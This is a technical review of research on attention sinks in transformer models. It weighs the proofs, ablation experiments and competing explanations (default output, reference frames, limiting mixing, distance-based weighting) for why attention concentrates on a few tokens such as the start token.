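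In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a softmax model needs an attention sink to solve one task of this kind. Each sequence starts with a token that carries no content. One later token, at a random position, is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Three coordinates mark each token's type, and the others hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

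The main theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that every model with a worst-case error of at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, put at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the start token at all non-trigger positions. The result does not depend on how the model was trained.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector is nearly zero.
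2. Suppose an accurate model leaves a fixed share of some ordinary position's attention on tokens with content. Its output there must still be zero. The value vectors can't achieve this by cancelling one another, because the same tokens also occur in shorter sequences with nothing to cancel them. The model must therefore map a whole set of different content vectors to nearly zero.
3. Take two vectors from this set that differ noticeably in one coordinate, and place each between the start token and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two vectors, but the model has erased that difference. The trigger's own value vector can't restore it, because it is the same in both sequences and only its weight can change.

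With several layers the guarantee is weaker: at least one layer must have a sink at some ordinary position.

Ran-Milo also proved that ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after the start token, so its weights needn't add up to one and can all be zero.

The matched experiment used sequences of 16 tokens. One-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, while ReLU models put almost none there and reached comparable accuracy. The same contrast appeared in models with two layers of two heads and four layers of four heads, although one softmax head in the larger model had no sink.

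Small language models show a similar difference. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) counts the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share was 18.2% with softmax, 0.4% when each weight was a separate sigmoid of its score with no normalisation, and 30.2% when the sigmoid weights had to add up to one. The validation losses were 3.73, 3.70 and 3.74 respectively. In models with a billion parameters, removing the requirement that weights add up to one cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

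The proof requires a task in which exactly one token is free of content and the same pairs of tokens occur at different positions. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* points out that position encoding can prevent such repeated pairs, and it proves a related result without assuming them. If a head must copy earlier tokens in some cases and output zero in others, the tokens for which it outputs zero must attend entirely to the start token. The result assumes that the start token's value is zero and that the token vectors meet certain geometric conditions, which the paper finds in pretrained models.

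A more practical objection is that a head may not need to output exactly zero. Real sink heads often put substantial attention on other tokens, and the value vectors of their sinks sometimes contribute meaningfully to the head's output.

### Replacing the sink with a constant

If a sink provides a default, its contribution shouldn't depend on the text. 大橋 (Ohashi), 木谷 and colleagues (2026), in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, tested whether sinks act like bias terms, which are learned constants added to a layer's output. For each layer, they averaged the vector that the start token adds to every position, then replaced the actual contribution with this average. As a control, they removed the contribution altogether. The table gives the increase in perplexity after changing all layers.

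| Model | Original perplexity | Sink replaced by a constant | Sink contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 |

In Mistral and Llama-2, replacing the sink's contribution with the constant preserves almost all of its effect. Removing the contribution does significant damage, so these models rely on a nonzero default. In both Qwen models, using the constant was worse than removing the contribution entirely.

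Ohashi and colleagues suggest that explicit bias terms take over the constant part in models that have them, such as Pythia. This can't explain Qwen3-8B, whose attention layers have no bias terms. Most of the damage in Qwen3-8B came from the first 30% of layers, where the constant raised perplexity by 6.19. The constant did no measurable harm in the middle and late layers, so the bias explanation may hold for those layers even in Qwen3-8B.

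They also found that the sink's contributions lie mostly along one direction. This is partly to be expected, because the start token can't attend to any other token. Its value vector in each layer is therefore the same in every text, and a head's contribution from it can vary only in size. The combined contribution varied little in either size or direction, which is better evidence. The varying part typically made up 1–10% of its squared length.

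The replacement leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the sink still takes weight away from other tokens. The experiment therefore tests what the sink adds to the output, and can't show what would happen if those tokens received that weight.

Vision transformers have both kinds of sink, those without a substantial value and those with one. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call the first "NOP" sinks, after the computer instruction that does nothing, and the second "broadcast" sinks, because they add a shared vector to many tokens. Setting a NOP sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representations, whereas giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the representations substantially. Replacing that value with the head's average sink value changed them much less, so most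 of what the sink broadcast was the same for every image.

Fesser and colleagues then trained an image model with gates that let heads suppress their own output. The number of NOP sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, as the default account predicts, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can therefore replace a NOP sink but not a broadcast sink. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, along with a penalty on carrying it through attention, reduced the number of broadcast sinks to 0.53.

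Even within one kind of model, sinks that look alike can contribute very different amounts to the output. In most of the vision-language models that Zhang and colleagues studied, image sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, they supplied most of the output.

A nonzero default output may also explain why an extra softmax term doesn't always displace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with a learned sink logit in each head. The logit became the main sink in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. If those other heads rely on the first token's constant vector, a logit that adds nothing to the output can't replace it. Another possibility is that they learned to use the first token as a sink before the logit became useful.

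### Reference frames

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that sinks are fixed points that let a model relate its token vectors to one another. They distinguish three types of reference frame and link each to a kind of position encoding.

| Frame | Reference points | Models | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One, usually the start token | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | Standard rotary |
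| Distributed | Several weaker ones | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | Scaled rotary |
| Bidirectional | The start and end tokens | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | A learned vector for each position |

The frames are measured on a network whose points are tokens, with links wherever attention exceeds a threshold. The *Fiedler value* measures how well connected the network is, and *Betti numbers* count its separate pieces and its loops. In the first layers, XLM-RoBERTa averaged 19.7 loops, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B had none. All the specialised heads in Llama focused on the beginning of the text, while 65% of the specialisation in Qwen2.5 was on commas.

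These measures detect differences between models, but they don't separate the three types cleanly. Ruscio and colleagues describe a change of sign in the correlation between connectivity and centralisation, as the threshold rises, as a reliable signature of distributed frames. However, their results show the same change in Llama and XLM-RoBERTa. Qwen2.5 averaged only 1.23 reference tokens, compared with 1.00 in Llama, which is few for a distributed system. Qwen2.5 also has a preference for the first position, since *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) suppressed its sink by changing the token vectors one layer earlier and found a weaker query-key preference for position 0.

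There is also a flaw in Ruscio and colleagues' argument that the first token has an advantage because rotary encoding doesn't rotate it. The encoding affects the score between two tokens only through the difference between their rotations, so adding 100 to every position number would rotate the first token and leave every score unchanged.

Training experiments confirm that sinks don't need a particular position encoding. In *When Attention Sink Emerges*, 18% of heads had a sink with rotary encoding, 33% with learned position vectors and 20% with no position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found first-token sinks in two-layer attention networks without position encoding, even when the data had no position bias. The rule that tokens can't attend to later ones was apparently enough to produce them. When several opening tokens were visible to every position,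 sinks formed on all of them.

The location of a sink also depends on the tokens. When Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token elsewhere in a text, it became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests of their ungated model. Su and colleagues report that in diffusion language models, sinks move during generation and removing them does little harm. These models evidently don't depend on one fixed reference point, though an anchor could in principle move.

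Ruscio and colleagues test the importance of sinks by deleting them from attention patterns and measuring how the distributions change. This test can't show whether a sink is an anchor or a default, because removing either would change where the attention goes.

Adding a key with a fixed value is a better test. *When Attention Sink Emerges* gave each head an extra learned key and kept its value vector fixed during training. If that value is zero, the key can receive attention weight but can't add a shared direction to the tokens.

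| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

The sink moved to the zero-valued key without hurting performance, and returned to the first token when the extra key's value vector became too large. This supports the default account, because if the sink's value served as an anchor, a constant nonzero vector should have worked at least as well as zero. The model might still have built a reference frame elsewhere, and the loss doesn't measure how stable that frame's coordinates are. But the experiment removes the main reason to think the attention sink itself has to supply the frame.

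### Limiting mixing

A head that attends broadly averages many tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make their vectors too similar. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this mixing. They bound how much a change to one token can affect another by summing over the paths between the two tokens through the layers. Each path's term is a product of attention weights, so a head that gives most of its weight to a sink weakens the paths between other tokens.

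To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect on the other tokens' vectors. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. This fits the theory, but the model always had a start token in training, so removing it could disrupt the model in other ways. They also found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, which fits their prediction that larger models need more protection from mixing.

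*Sink vs. diagonal patterns* shows that spreading attention doesn't always make token vectors more similar, because the value and output matrices can push them apart. In the trained models it covers, though, replacing a head's actual attention with uniform attention generally made the vectors considerably more similar.

The main weakness of the mixing account is that it doesn't explain why heads use a sink. A head could also prevent mixing by having each token attend to itself, which the paper calls diagonal attention. In practice, 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the querying token.

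One reason to prefer a sink to diagonal attention is that it can need smaller query and key weights. Suppose a text has a start token and 256 other tokens, all with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the head needs a score lead of κ. A query-key matrix with a single nonzero singular value of κ√257, or about 16κ, can produce a sink. The corresponding matrix for diagonal attention has 257 singular values of κ, which add up to 257κ. Weight decay on separate query and key matrices penalises the sum of the singular values, so it favours the sink.

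Trained one-block models showed a similar difference on a copying task. Beyond 100 tokens, the penalty on parameter size grew roughly as the length to the power 0.09 for sinks and 0.94 for diagonal attention. This comparison assumes certain kinds of token vectors and tasks, and a token that attends to itself gets an update that may be useful. Still, the comparison fits the finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges* that moderate weight decay increased the number of sinks. Sinks also formed without weight decay, so the penalty can't be the only reason they form.

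The half-space condition for a sink requires, among other things, that all the querying tokens lie on one side of a plane through the origin. No head can therefore make both a token x and its opposite −x prefer the same sink.

The full condition holds if every other token has a negative dot product with the start token's vector. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns* measured these vectors in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. In the inner layers, no sampled token had a positive cosine with the start token. Every head in those layers could therefore form a sink, though this doesn't explain what sinks are for.

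### Distance without key lengths

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) offers an explanation that isn't specific to transformers. Suppose a head weights tokens by exp(−b‖q − k‖²), where b is a positive constant, so that nearer keys get more weight. The ‖q‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. If all keys have the same length, ‖k‖² cancels too, which leaves only the dot product and gives ordinary softmax attention. If key lengths vary, ordinary attention differs from distance weighting because it leaves out the penalty for long keys.

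Key lengths varied in every layer of nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. Balasubramanian argues that attention is therefore "blind" to key length, and that models compensate by concentrating attention on a few tokens. But a dot product depends on key length, since doubling a key doubles its logit. Attention does lack one particular penalty, but the identity doesn't show that a model needs it.

Unlike transformers, Mamba and RWKV process text recurrently, but one can still reconstruct how strongly each earlier token influences later ones. Balasubramanian compared the weight on the top source token in each model, using texts of 128 tokens.

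| Architecture | Peak concentration | Depth at which it first exceeds 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine transformers | 0.57–0.78 | 9–25% |
| Four Mamba models | 0.23–0.31 | 56–81% |
| RWKV-4 | 0.28 | 42% |

Balasubramanian warns that the reconstructed weights aren't directly comparable in size with softmax weights, but both figures for the recurrent models are far above the uniform share of 0.008. Interventions also link the concentration to the routing mechanism. Freezing the gate that controls how strongly each token enters Mamba's memory removed the concentration, and slowing how quickly old tokens fade in RWKV made it appear earlier.

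In graph attention, which averages over neighbours in a network, node vectors collapsed into fewer dimensions than in a matched model with fixed averaging weights. This is evidence about collapse more than about sinks, because the number of neighbours limits how concentrated graph attention can be.

Mamba's weights don't have to add up to one, so its concentration seems to conflict with the ReLU result. The conflict depends partly on how a sink is defined. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude most of the Mamba values, and could also miss similarly weak concentration in language models with sigmoid attention. Normalisation may be necessary for strong sinks like those in Ran-Milo's task, while other mechanisms produce milder concentration.

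But the ReLU models are a serious problem for the claim that the similarity metric causes concentration in general. They use the same dot products as softmax models and fit Balasubramanian's definition of a content-based router, yet they solve the task without a sink. Balasubramanian accepts that such a router would count against the hypothesis if it lacked the predicted signature.

The paper's own experiment with attention residuals, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, raises another difficulty. Their keys all have the same length, so the missing penalty cancels and there is nothing to compensate for. The top source still received 64% of the weight, compared with 25% under uniform weighting. Balasubramanian concludes that concentration doesn't require varying key lengths, which means the identity explains little about it.

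### Purpose and route

A sink's purpose doesn't compete with saturation along a direction, which describes how a head could come to serve that purpose. Ran-Milo's task makes this concrete. Let e_s, e_t and e_o be the unit vectors that mark the start token, the trigger and ordinary tokens, and give the head the query-key matrix

c(e_o − e_t)e_sᵀ.

An ordinary token then gives the start token a score of c and every other token a score of 0. The trigger gives the start token −c and every other token 0, so it averages the other tokens as required. If the value matrix erases the start token and copies the rest, a large enough c makes the output as accurate as desired. An ordinary token at the last of 16 positions puts a weight of 0.78 on the start token when c = 4 and 0.995 when c = 8.

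Zero error would require an infinite c, so training always pushes c upward, but more weakly as attention saturates. A model that learned the task this way would follow a single routing direction in weight space. Fesser and colleagues found a related sign in one-layer models that had to suppress their output for some tokens. In the models with sinks, the trained query-key matrices had one dominant singular value.

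The mixing account is compatible with growth along one direction but doesn't require attention to saturate. Moving 60% of the attention weight to a sink considerably weakens the paths between other tokens, whereas a head that must output zero needs to move nearly all of it. A reference frame could also form through growth along one direction, but the evidence for reference frames doesn't favor that route over others. The metric account proposes a cause of concentration but doesn't specify how the logits would grow.

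None of this shows that trained models take the route in the example, because Ran-Milo's theorem applies to every sufficiently accurate model, including one whose routing directions kept turning until the end of training. But the task would be a good place to test the growth reading, because the relevant coordinates are known in advance. One could save the query-key matrix throughout training and measure how much of the start token's lead comes from these coordinates, without inferring a routing direction from the principal components of the path.
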